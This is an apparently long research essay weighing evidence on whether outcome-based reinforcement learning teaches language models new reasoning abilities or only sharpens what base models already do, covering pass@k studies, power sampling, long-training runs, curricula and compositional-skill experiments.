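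Suppose a hard problem takes three steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its success rate is 0.1%, so almost every group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer. If easier problems use the same steps, and training on them raises the success rate of each step to 50%, the success rate on the hard problem becomes 12.5%. A group would then contain a correct rollout about 66% of the time, even if the hard problem had never produced a reward before. Curricula rely on this kind of transfer.

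Some transfer did happen in the training runs by Yue and colleagues, where pass@1 more than doubled on held-back problems that had supplied no rewards. But pass@256 on those problems hardly changed, so the runs show transfer to problems that the model sometimes solved, which is less than the three-step example requires.

Sharing parameters across problems can also hurt performance. *POPE* (2026) describes "ray interference", in which further gains on problems the model can already solve compete with progress on new ones. Training might keep improving performance on the solvable problems while making correct rollouts on the new ones even rarer. This could produce the crossover even though the model is never rewarded for losing the ability to solve a problem.

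The KL penalty does not set a fixed limit either, because its effect depends on β and on the reference model. DeepSeek replaced the reference model during R1-Zero's training. If a run does this and reaches the optimum before each replacement, the multipliers compound. Two rounds at 1/β = 5 would multiply the odds of success by about 22,000, raising a success rate of 0.01% to 69%.

### Sharpening towards what the model finds likely

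The derivation so far assumes a checker that knows the right answer. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model can improve without one. They start by observing that language models are often better at judging responses than at producing them. Finding the most likely response to a prompt can be computationally intractable, but calculating the probability of a given response is easy. A model may therefore contain "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling seldom brings out.

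Their definition of sharpening is narrower than the one used above. It means moving a model towards responses with a high "self-reward", a score computed from the base model alone. In most of their theory the self-reward is log π₀(y), the log-probability of the whole response. One method samples N responses per prompt, picks the most probable and fine-tunes the model on it. Another uses RL with a KL penalty. Putting r(y) = log π₀(y) into the formula for the optimum gives

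π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

RL that rewards the model's own confidence raises the base distribution to a power. As β shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the most likely response.

Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on how many samples this takes. The bound depends on a coverage coefficient, which is the average over prompts of 1/π₀(y*), where y* is the base model's most likely response. If y* has a probability of one in a thousand on every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000. In the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and reads off probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient.

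The theorem resembles the zero-signal argument, but its limit applies to learning from a fixed base model's samples, whereas outcome-based RL samples from the model as it trains. A method that does this and also explores deliberately can need far fewer samples if what it learns from some responses carries over to others. The saving depends on the structure of the family of models, and in the worst case there is none. Standard GRPO lacks the explicit exploration bonus used in the proof, so the proof does not guarantee that GRPO escapes the limit.

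### Sampling from a power of the base distribution

If RL mainly shifts probability towards responses that are already likely under the base model, better sampling might achieve the same result without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by trying to sample from the distribution proportional to π₀(y)^α, with α = 4.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it sharpens one token choice at a time, whereas the power distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose a response can open with A, which has one continuation and a total probability of 0.4, or with B, which has two continuations that give complete responses with a probability of 0.3 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the probability of opening with A is 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴), or about 16%. Under the power distribution with an exponent of 4, it is 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.3⁴ +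 0.3⁴), or about 61%, because A leads to the most likely complete response. Karan and Du argue that this helps reasoning, where an early step that looks attractive can lead only to poor continuations.

Nobody can sample from the power distribution directly, because normalizing it would require adding up every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant:

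1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The algorithm keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely it is under π₀^α compared with the old version, corrected for how easily the model proposes each.
4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block and the process repeats, with earlier text still open to revision.

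The algorithm never checks whether an answer is correct. Karan and Du compared it with GRPO training on the MATH dataset. MATH500 comes from the same dataset, HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The scores are percentages for a single final response.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
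| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

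On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 86% of GRPO's gain for both Qwen models. Lowering the temperature alone recovered 67% for the mathematics model and 54% for the general one, so much of RL's apparent benefit in this comparison comes from sampling the base model at an untuned temperature. Yue and colleagues lowered the temperature for both models in each pair, which makes their single-attempt comparison less vulnerable to this problem.

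The results for Phi are weaker evidence about RL. GRPO barely improved its mathematics and cut its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so power sampling was being compared with a poor training run. Phi had also been instruction-tuned, so it is not strictly a base model.

Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. With several attempts per problem on MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better with power sampling than after GRPO. With many attempts, power sampling did as well as ordinary sampling from the base model. Single-attempt accuracy can therefore improve without reducing the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts.

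The method requires extra computation every time the model is used. With ten rewriting attempts per block and responses averaging 679 tokens, it generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The multiplier grows with length, and by the same formula a 10,000-token response would need about 130 times as many. RL does most of its extra computation once, during training. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, try to reduce the computation by rewriting mainly at high-entropy positions, where the model spreads probability across many possible next tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) instead keeps a population of partial responses, and reports speeds 7 to 40 times those of the original method, with equal or better scores in 13 of 16 tests.

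### Does power sampling work for the stated reason?

Talwar and colleagues argue that these methods do not sample from the power distribution within a realistic budget. They found that at high α, the Metropolis–Hastings version behaves like a hill climber, accepting a rewrite only if it is more likely than the current response. In Power-SMC, a population of 64 partial responses shrank to the equivalent of about eight within 64 tokens, and the final population descended from only six distinct beginnings.

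They then tried a cruder method that isn't designed to match the power distribution. It generates 16 low-temperature samples in parallel, and every 64 tokens it keeps the four most likely and copies them. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone. On GPQA it did worse than Power-SMC, but simply choosing the response with the highest average token probability did slightly better than Power-SMC on all three models.

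To test whether the power distribution is a good target, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best scores of any method they tried on that model. But Phi-3.5-mini scored lower on MATH500 than it did with Power-SMC (43.6% against 46.6%), and the Qwen base model collapsed into very short responses. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by at most 1, so a short, useless response can be more probable than a full solution. The samplers seem to avoid this failure because they never get close to the power distribution.

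This is a serious objection to the theory behind power sampling, but it does little to weaken the sharpening view. If anything, it is striking that a method as simple as choosing among the model's own responses by likelihood alone works so well. The harder problem for the sharpening view is that choosing by likelihood works well only when the model's likely responses tend to be right.

If a problem has just two possible responses, a correct one with probability 1% and a wrong one with probability 99%, reward-based reweighting with 1/β = 5 raises the correct response to 60%. Power sampling with α = 4 lowers it to about one in a hundred million. The two methods have similar effects on problems where the base model is usually right, but their effects differ where it is usually wrong.

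In one test on harder problems, power sampling gave little or no improvement. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it with Qwen3-4B-Base on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Power sampling scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling and below the 11.1% from always taking the most likely next token. On the 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.75%, close to the 13.33% from that same rule. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The power sampling results therefore support the claim that much of RL's gain on moderately hard benchmarks was available in the base model. They have not shown the same for competition problems, where a checker supplies information that the model's own confidence does not.

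### Training for several attempts

Ordinary outcome-based RL maximizes the average success rate. Raising the success rate on one problem from 90% to 100% counts as much as raising it on another from zero to 10%, and is often easier. A developer who wants coverage can train for pass@k instead. For a problem with success rate p, the slope of pass@k is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 4, the slope is 3.9 at a success rate of 1%, 0.5 at 50% and 0.004 at 90%, so improving further on a problem the model already usually solves adds little.

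Matrenok and colleagues derived the optimum for this objective with a KL penalty. It has the same form as before, except that the reward is multiplied by k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹, where p* is the success rate at the optimum itself. Solving their equation for 1/β = 5 gives these success rates:

| Base model | Optimum for one attempt | Optimum for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 32% |
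| 1% | 60% | 40% |
| 10% | 94% | 52% |
| 50% | 99% | 67% |

Training for pass@4 leaves the model less reliable on easier problems than training for a single attempt does, and puts more effort into problems the model rarely solves. Neither objective lowers the success rate on any problem at its optimum, so the one-attempt objective does not directly require the model to solve a narrower range of problems. It does concentrate the training signal on problems near the model's current ability. When learning those problems changes parameters that other problems depend on, this concentration could be enough to put the others out of reach.

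Matrenok and colleagues trained two models on MATH and tested them on AIME 2026, which appeared after both starting models. Training for one attempt gave gains that shrank as the number of test attempts grew. Training for two or four attempts usually gave a smaller gain at one test attempt but a larger gain when more attempts were allowed. On hard programming problems, the starting model caught up with the version trained for one attempt as the number of test attempts grew, while the versions trained for several attempts kept more of their advantage. One of the methods needs only one new response per prompt once it has estimated each problem's difficulty, so its benefit comes from how it weights problems and does not depend on sampling large groups.

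*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports similar gains. Models trained with a larger k solved more problems, including harder ones, and made progress on difficult problem sets where ordinary training had stalled. Changing k during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k, which suggests that training can at least partly avoid the trade-off between reliability and coverage.

The way a run samples its rollouts also affects how much coverage it loses. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which a model uses tools over several turns. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, post-training raised the share of tasks that Gemma-4-31B solved in all 128 attempts from 0% to 26%, and the share it never solved from 12.4% to 44%. Outcome-based RL may not account for all of this change, because the developers had not fully disclosed their training recipes and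 the base model ran with a different prompt and tool interface. In their own RL runs, Oh, Zeng and colleagues raised the sampling temperature on hard tasks and lowered it on easy ones. Compared with a fixed temperature, this improved single-attempt accuracy and lost less coverage.

In these results, changing the objective or the sampling reduces narrowing, so it is hard to blame narrowing on reinforcement learning as such. The results are weaker evidence that RL expands capability. Most of the comparisons are with ordinary RL, and a method can beat ordinary RL at large k just by preserving more of the base model's ability to solve problems it could already solve. Pass@k training still needs a first success, because a group with no correct rollouts also scores zero on pass@k.

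## The case that training solves what the base model cannot

People who think outcome-based RL can expand what a model solves can accept the results of the crossover experiments but argue that most of them were poor tests of the question. The training runs were often short, and they used mathematics, which is already common in base models' training data. When a base model solves 95% of a benchmark within 256 attempts, few problems remain on which training could show an expansion.

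*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL when always choosing the most likely next token, but got right afterwards. With ordinary sampling, the base model solved each of them within 64 attempts, and about 24% of its attempts were correct. This result is compatible with the view that RL expands what a model can solve, because a mathematics model is unlikely to reach its limits on school word problems.

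More generally, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning in other fields often starts from a randomly initialized network, which has no useful behaviour to sharpen, and still produces complex skills. If the same holds for language models, the base model does not in principle limit what training can achieve, and training usually stalls for lack of successes to learn from. A fair test would train for a long time on tasks the base model has rarely seen, with some way to learn from problems on which every rollout fails.

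### Longer training on less familiar tasks

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues tested long training on a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using a mix of mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. According to *BroRL* (2025), a follow-up, the gains levelled off at about 3,000 steps. By comparison, Yue and colleagues' longest GRPO run lasted 450 steps.

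Several changes to GRPO kept the run going. Liu and colleagues periodically replaced the reference model, as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero, so that the KL penalty would not keep the model close to where it started. They also set the upper clipping limit separately from the lower one, which lets an unlikely token gain probability faster, and they filtered out problems on which every rollout got the same reward.

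Their main claim was that on many tasks the starting model never produced a correct solution, however often they sampled it, while the trained model succeeded every time. If so, training added capabilities that no reasonable amount of sampling would have found in the starting model.

Wu and colleagues retested the claim with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Four ProRL authors, including the lead author, took part, so the retest was unlikely to be hostile to that paper. The puzzles came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of tasks that a program generates and checks.

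| Reasoning Gym tasks | Result with many attempts |
|---|---|
| Nine tasks, including a hard graph-colouring task | The starting model caught up, and both models solved everything |
| arc_1d, boxnet, graph_color_vertex20 | The trained model stayed ahead at the largest budget tested |
| leg_counting, family_relationships, power_function | The starting model overtook the trained one |

ProRL's best evidence for expansion is the three tasks in the middle row. In arc_1d, the model must infer the rule that turns one row of coloured cells into another. In boxnet, it must plan how to move boxes to their destinations, and in graph_color_vertex20, it must colour a 20-point network so that no two linked points match. All three are very different from the competition problems used in most pass@k studies, as the expansion view would predict.

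ProRL training added almost no mathematics questions to those the starting model could already solve. Only 0.7% of the questions that ProRL's second version solved were new. On AIME 2024, the starting model reached 93.3% with 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3% for ProRL's first version.

Wu and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how likely solutions written by stronger models were under each model, with lower perplexity meaning more likely. On OlympiadBench questions that only ProRL solved, the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's solutions fell from 1.41 under the starting model to 1.28 under ProRL, so training had made good solutions more likely. But on AIME 2024 questions that neither model solved, the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions rose from 8.76 to 14.91. Perplexity is a crude measure here because it can miss a single decisive step, but if longer training were gradually making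 those problems solvable, we would expect it to fall.

*BroRL* suggests that extra training steps alone had stopped helping. Continuing with ProRL's 16 rollouts per prompt moved the average mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.08 and then back to 62.02. *BroRL* instead sampled 512 rollouts per prompt, with a similar total number of responses. For a problem the model solves 0.1% of the time, this raises the chance of at least one correct rollout from 1.6% to 40%. The average coding score rose by 1.48 points with 512 rollouts, compared with 0.74 for more steps with 16. These gains are small, and we cannot tell from an average score whether the model solved any problem that its starting point could not.

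### Supplying a signal where every attempt fails

Larger groups help only if a correct rollout turns up eventually. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a way to train on problems where none does. Its curriculum also brings in a teacher model. Each of three rounds goes as follows:

1. The current model attempts every training problem up to 256 times. Problems that it first solves between attempts 33 and 256 go into a "Frontier" group, and problems that it never solves go into a "Beyond" group.
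2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems from these two groups. The prompt asks it to check its work halfway through and to explore another method.
3. The model trains on those solutions by ordinary fine-tuning, and then on a wider range of problems with GRPO.

Curriculum training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary outcome-based RL lowered it by 0.5. The paper reports 538 cases in which a starting model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, and the curriculum-trained model solved 226 of them. Since 350 cases were unsolved after training, the trained models must also have failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved. That is about six gains for each loss, whereas ProRL lost more questions than it gained.

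I would not rely on the exact counts, because the paper lists 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, but the paper's pass@256 scores imply 53. Excluding that model, the figure is 173 out of 452.

Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model distilled from a version of R1, solved none of the 30 AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only five within 256 attempts. A tight limit on response length could cause such low scores by cutting solutions off before they finish. If that happened here, some of the gain from training may come from learning to finish sooner.

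More seriously, the study does not separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effect of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can raise pass@k by itself, as the distillation results showed. Each round used only 20 to 43 solutions, but the curriculum selected ones at or just past the limit of what the model could do. A run with the same fine-tuning and no GRPO would show how much the RL stage contributed.

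Clay and colleagues kept the teacher out of their main runs and changed the reward. In one experiment, they trained models to produce a misquoted line from the film *Forrest Gump*. The all-or-nothing version of the reward paid only for responses containing the exact line. The other version gave partial credit:

reward = max(0, 1 − D/n)

Here D is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the response into the target, and n is the length of the longer of the two. The target has 68 characters, so a response of the same length that needs 17 edits scores 0.75. Most responses will have different scores, so training can reinforce the better ones long before any response matches the target exactly.

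In a second experiment, they trained a model on a single AIME 2025 problem, which is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), and the two factors give 67 and 51 pairs. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. A 32B language model graded each response, giving credit for five steps, from setting up the factorization (0.05) to subtracting the double-counted pair (0.25). A correct final answer scored 1, and 118, which counts (0, 0) twice, scored 0.6.

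| Task | Model | Success before RL | After all-or-nothing reward | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film quotation | Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| | Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME problem | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with vanishing support in the base model, and that the limits found by Yue and colleagues come from sparse rewards. The second and last rows do show a large benefit from partial credit. (The paper describes the all-or-nothing run on Qwen3-1.7B as failing entirely, although by its own table the success rate rose about twentyfold.)

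But neither row shows that training expanded what a model could do, because repeated sampling could already reach both targets. A model that succeeds 0.48% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, and one that succeeds 3.92% of the time hardly ever needs that many. The most important case is Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts. Partial credit did not help it at all.

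The AIME experiment also included a version of the model that Clay and colleagues had trained away from the correct answer, 117. With partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never answered 117. They interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. They may be right, but a response of 118 also receives exactly 0.6, so the model could have learned to give that answer instead.

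### Whether guided training is still outcome-based

*ProRL* changed the length of training and *BroRL* changed the number of attempts. Neither changed what the reward does, so their results clearly bear on outcome-based RL. The edit-distance reward is harder to classify because it scores only the finished text, but does so by measuring the distance to a known target. No such measure exists for a theorem nobody has proved. Programming comes closer to having one, because a developer can base the reward on the share of tests that a program passes.

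The reward for the AIME problem gives credit for steps that people had worked out in advance, so it is not outcome-based. The curriculum study uses an outcome-based reward in its GRPO stage, but only after the model has trained on a teacher's solutions.

Suppose a teacher's solution contains a trick that the model would never have tried, and GRPO then makes the model use it reliably. The finished model can solve problems its base model couldn't, but the trick came from the teacher, and reinforcement learning sharpened it. The trick's origin may not matter to someone choosing a training method, but it matters a great deal to whether rewarding outcomes creates new search. That is why I put more weight on ProRL's three puzzle tasks than on the curriculum's much larger gains.

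### Zero-RL at a trillion parameters

ProRL is a very small model by current standards. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied zero-RL to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which has a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. The researchers, mostly at Renmin University of China and Ant Group, also trained a 104B model from the same family for comparison.

The first stage of training largely followed R1-Zero's method. Tang and colleagues raised the limit on response length from 4,000 tokens to 64,000, doubling it every 800 steps. They then went back to the original base model and fine-tuned it on the RL-trained model's shortest correct responses, with redundant passages removed. They ran a second RL stage on this fine-tuned model without the KL penalty. A third stage trained the model to work within three different length limits, which slightly reduced accuracy.

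The scores below are single-attempt accuracy in percent, averaged over 64 runs. HMMT is a competition run by Harvard and MIT students, and IMOAnswerBench consists of olympiad-style problems with short answers.

| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104B, first RL stage | 71.2 | 65.3 | 50.3 | – |
| 1T, first RL stage | 89.1 | 84.2 | 66.2 | 59.3 |
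| 1T, fine-tuned on its own shortened responses | 92.3 | 88.1 | 71.2 | 63.8 |
| 1T, second RL stage | 93.5 | 92.5 | 78.1 | 72.7 |

These are strong results for a model that never saw human-written reasoning after pretraining, and Tang and colleagues also report that it began to check its own work. But even high single-attempt scores can't show whether training gave the model new abilities or sharpened the ones it already had.

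Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1024 during early training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that zero-RL has a discovery phase, in which the range of solvable problems grows, followed by a longer sharpening phase. If they are right, both camps have been describing parts of the same process.

The evidence for the discovery phase is weaker than it sounds. Their discussion includes no separate pass@1024 score for the base model and no list of the problems the model gained. An early rise could also have other causes. By their account, the base model writes short responses and seldom works step by step, so some of its early failures might come from stopping too soon or ignoring the required answer format. The response limit also grew during the run, which could raise pass@1024 if the evaluation used the longer limit too. With a few worked examples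 and a longer response limit, the base model might have scored higher from the start.

Early gains can also disappear. Wu and colleagues followed a much smaller model through training and found that its coverage of AIME 2025 and Minerva rose at intermediate checkpoints but ended lower than it started. Ring-Zero's pass@1024 levelled off instead, which may be due to its scale or training recipe.

Tang and colleagues accept that RL has limits. They describe the early phase as unlocking patterns that were dormant after pretraining. They also call the pretrained model's knowledge a "rigid upper bound" and write that RL cannot invent a proof technique that was missing from the pretraining data. This is quite close to the sharpening view, though their experiments do not test it directly.

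### Does scale favour expansion?

The 1T model reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 training steps, while the 104B model reached only 71.7% after 5,200. The larger model might find rare solutions more often, which would give it more successes to learn from. It might also have been better before training. We can't separate these explanations using scores from after training alone, because measuring a gain requires the base model's score too.

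Fine-tuning the 104B base model on responses from a first-stage RL model, apparently the 1T one, raised its AIME 2024 score to 86.2%, 15 points above what RL on the 104B model itself had reached. This suggests that exploration during RL, rather than capacity, had limited the smaller model.

Small-model studies might therefore underestimate what RL can add at scale, but they could also overestimate it. In Wu and colleagues' counts, the 14B models gained very little, perhaps because a strong starting model leaves fewer problems on an ordinary benchmark that it hasn't solved but could learn to solve. I don't think anyone can extrapolate from 1.5B or 14B parameters to a trillion with much confidence.

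### Tasks that take many turns

Most of these experiments involve a model that writes one response and stops. Developers increasingly train models as agents, which call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* argues that the usual pass@k result does not hold for agents. It measures pass@(k,T), where k is the number of attempts and T is the number of rounds of interaction allowed in each. On tool-use tasks, the RL-trained agent's lead over the base model widened as k grew, whereas in static mathematics the base model catches up with or overtakes the RL-trained model.

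Interaction could make this kind of difference because later steps depend on what earlier steps reveal. An agent may have to find a database table's name before it can query the table. If it always stops after the first search, a thousand separate attempts will not help much.

The length of a task matters too. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which have to go right, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time. No practical amount of sampling from the base model would have produced the whole sequence, so by the definition used so far this is capability expansion, even though training only sharpened steps the base model already did routinely. The example exaggerates the effect by assuming that the model never recovers from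 a mistake. Still, the two camps may disagree less about long tasks than they appear to.

But agentic training does not always widen coverage. In Oh, Zeng and colleagues' WebShop comparison, the share of never-solved tasks more than tripled after post-training. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the limits of the base model remain "largely unbreached" and attributes this to rare rewards, the enormous number of possible actions, and training only on the model's own actions. The pass@(k,T) result is therefore one finding that points towards expansion, in a setting where there are good reasons to expect it. I want to see it repeated with other agents and environments.

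### What frontier results can show

Companies carry out the largest RL runs and seldom release the matching base models. Outside researchers can therefore study only what the finished systems do. They can't sample the base models a thousand times, so they can't run the comparison that the rest of this debate depends on.

Solving an open mathematical problem looks like the clearest case of going beyond the base model. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős problems, chose them for their difficulty and significance. A system has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

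A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models tested solved none. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Across all the attempts, Astra solved five problems. It solved one in all six attempts, another in all four, and two others in one of three attempts each.

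Nobody had published solutions to these problems when Epoch built the benchmark, so Astra can't have memorized them. But its base model might still have written the same new proofs once in a few hundred attempts. Epoch reports no base-model comparison, so even with six successes out of six, we can't tell whether RL taught Astra something its base model lacked or made it reliably solve problems that the base model could already solve occasionally.

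The results also don't isolate the effect of training on outcomes. Astra differs from the other models in more than its RL, and Epoch notes that AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their own mathematical results. The benchmark's agent also does some of the searching. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the agent can hand work to subagents, keep notes, run computer algebra, consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and keep revising until a proof passes the checker or the budget runs out. Astra's two official solutions took 15 and 16 hours. Measuring how much of that success came from RL would require running Astra's base model in the same agent, with the same problems and budget, probably after a little fine-tuning so that it could use the tools.

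## The case that training combines old skills into new procedures

A middle view is that outcome-based RL rarely teaches a skill from nothing, but can teach a model to combine skills it already has. A child who can multiply and subtract still has to learn long division, which uses both in a particular order. If RL teaches procedures in a similar way, the base model may have every skill a procedure requires and still be unable to carry it out.

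Ordinary mathematics benchmarks are a poor test of this view because nobody knows exactly which techniques, or combinations of them, a model's pretraining data included. Researchers have therefore designed small artificial tasks in which they teach a model each skill separately and hold back the combinations, so they know what it was trained on before RL.

### Learning to nest functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 short functions that transform strings of characters. They gave the functions meaningless names, such as func_16, so that a model could not guess what a function did. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages:

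1. The model read a function's definition and predicted its output for a given string. Yuan and colleagues kept correct responses, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 116,000 or so examples. The model therefore had to memorize what each function did. Every example used a single function.
2. The model practised with RL on problems that showed only the function names, and earned a reward when its final string was correct. These problems combined functions from one part of the set. Yuan and colleagues kept the other functions for testing.

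A problem's level is the number of functions it nests. One Level 3 problem applies three functions to "htoek":

- Removing the vowels gives "htk".
- Doubling every character gives "hhttkk".
- Alternating lower and upper case gives "hHtTkK".

The order matters because changing the case before doubling would give "hhTTkk". The model from the first stage answered "hToEk". It changed the case but skipped the other two functions. After RL on Level 2 problems, the model gave the right answer, although it first doubled the letters of the original string and then went back to remove the vowels.

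The scores below are for single attempts at problems built from the held-out functions.

| Second-stage training | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0 | near 0 |
| RL on Level 2 problems | 64% | 27% | about 15% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct Level 2 responses | 15% | 2.6% at most | – |

The RL model in the middle row had never practised nesting three functions, or nesting these particular functions at all, so it had learned something general about nested problems, but it was still unreliable. A model that applied each function correctly 90% of the time would score 73% on Level 3.

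Yuan and colleagues found both patterns that the two camps describe when they sampled the models repeatedly. On Levels 1 and 2, the starting model caught up with the RL model as the number of attempts grew. On Level 5, the RL model's lead widened from about 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. The RL model must therefore have solved at least a quarter of the Level 5 test problems, about 64 of 256, on which the starting model failed all 1,024 times. RL expanded what the model could solve within a practical number of attempts, with no teacher's solutions or partial credit during RL.

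RL on Level 2 problems also changed the kinds of errors the model made. Yuan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the responses to Level 3 problems. More than half of the starting model's failures ignored the nesting, and most of the rest misread it. After the training, no response ignored the nesting, and most failures came from applying a single function wrongly.

An alternative explanation for these results is that RL might have removed a bad habit that fine-tuning had created. The first stage trained the model on 116,000 examples that all ended after one function, which may have taught it to stop there. Prompting the starting model to work outwards from the innermost function would help test this. But fine-tuning on correct Level 2 responses barely helped, even though it should also have removed such a habit.

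### Why fine-tuning did worse

The fine-tuning in that comparison ran for several rounds, and in each one the latest model attempted Level 2 problems and trained on its own correct responses. The problems and answer checks were the same as in RL, but the fine-tuned model learned only from correct responses, whereas RL also lowers the probability of incorrect ones.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar contrast in an expression-rewriting task. Fine-tuning on successful attempts produced many shortcuts, often invalid, while RL concentrated on valid steps that the model could reuse. Both methods explored a comparable amount, so the difference came from how selective the training was.

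Neither comparison shows that supervised training in general can't teach nesting. Yuan and colleagues did not fine-tune on solutions from a stronger model, and those might have taught nesting more clearly than solutions a weak model got right by luck.

### Transfer to another task

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether practice with strings would help with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14.

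A model fine-tuned on the basic skills of both the string task and Countdown solved about 17% of three-number Countdown problems. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included nested functions raised it to 35%. With four numbers, the model trained on nested functions solved about 6%, while the others solved almost none. None of these models had practised Countdown with RL. A model that had learned to nest string functions but had no Countdown training failed completely, which suggests that a model has to learn the basic skills first.

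Countdown is closer to search than the string task, because the player has to find the right operations. But RL on nested functions may have transferred to Countdown because it taught a general way of combining skills, or only because it taught a habit of working through several steps before answering. Single-function problems do not require that habit, so the model trained on them is only a partial control.

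### The skills a model needs first

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that require a model to combine memorized facts with facts in a passage it is reading. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The passage names the editor, but the model has to recall her partner. Cheng and colleagues invented the people and biographies, so pretraining could not have supplied the answers.

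They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on memory questions and passage questions separately, and another copy on the combined questions. Before any RL, the two copies scored as follows on combined questions:

| Fine-tuning | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an untrained relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

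(An appendix gives 8% instead of 18% for what appears to be the same test.)

Both copies then had the same RL on combined questions. The copy that had learned the skills separately improved greatly and stayed clearly ahead of its pre-RL version at every number of attempts up to 512. The copy that had started with combined questions lost its lead over its pre-RL version by about 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL builds a new skill when the model has already learned the separate skills it requires, and otherwise only amplifies what fine-tuning taught.

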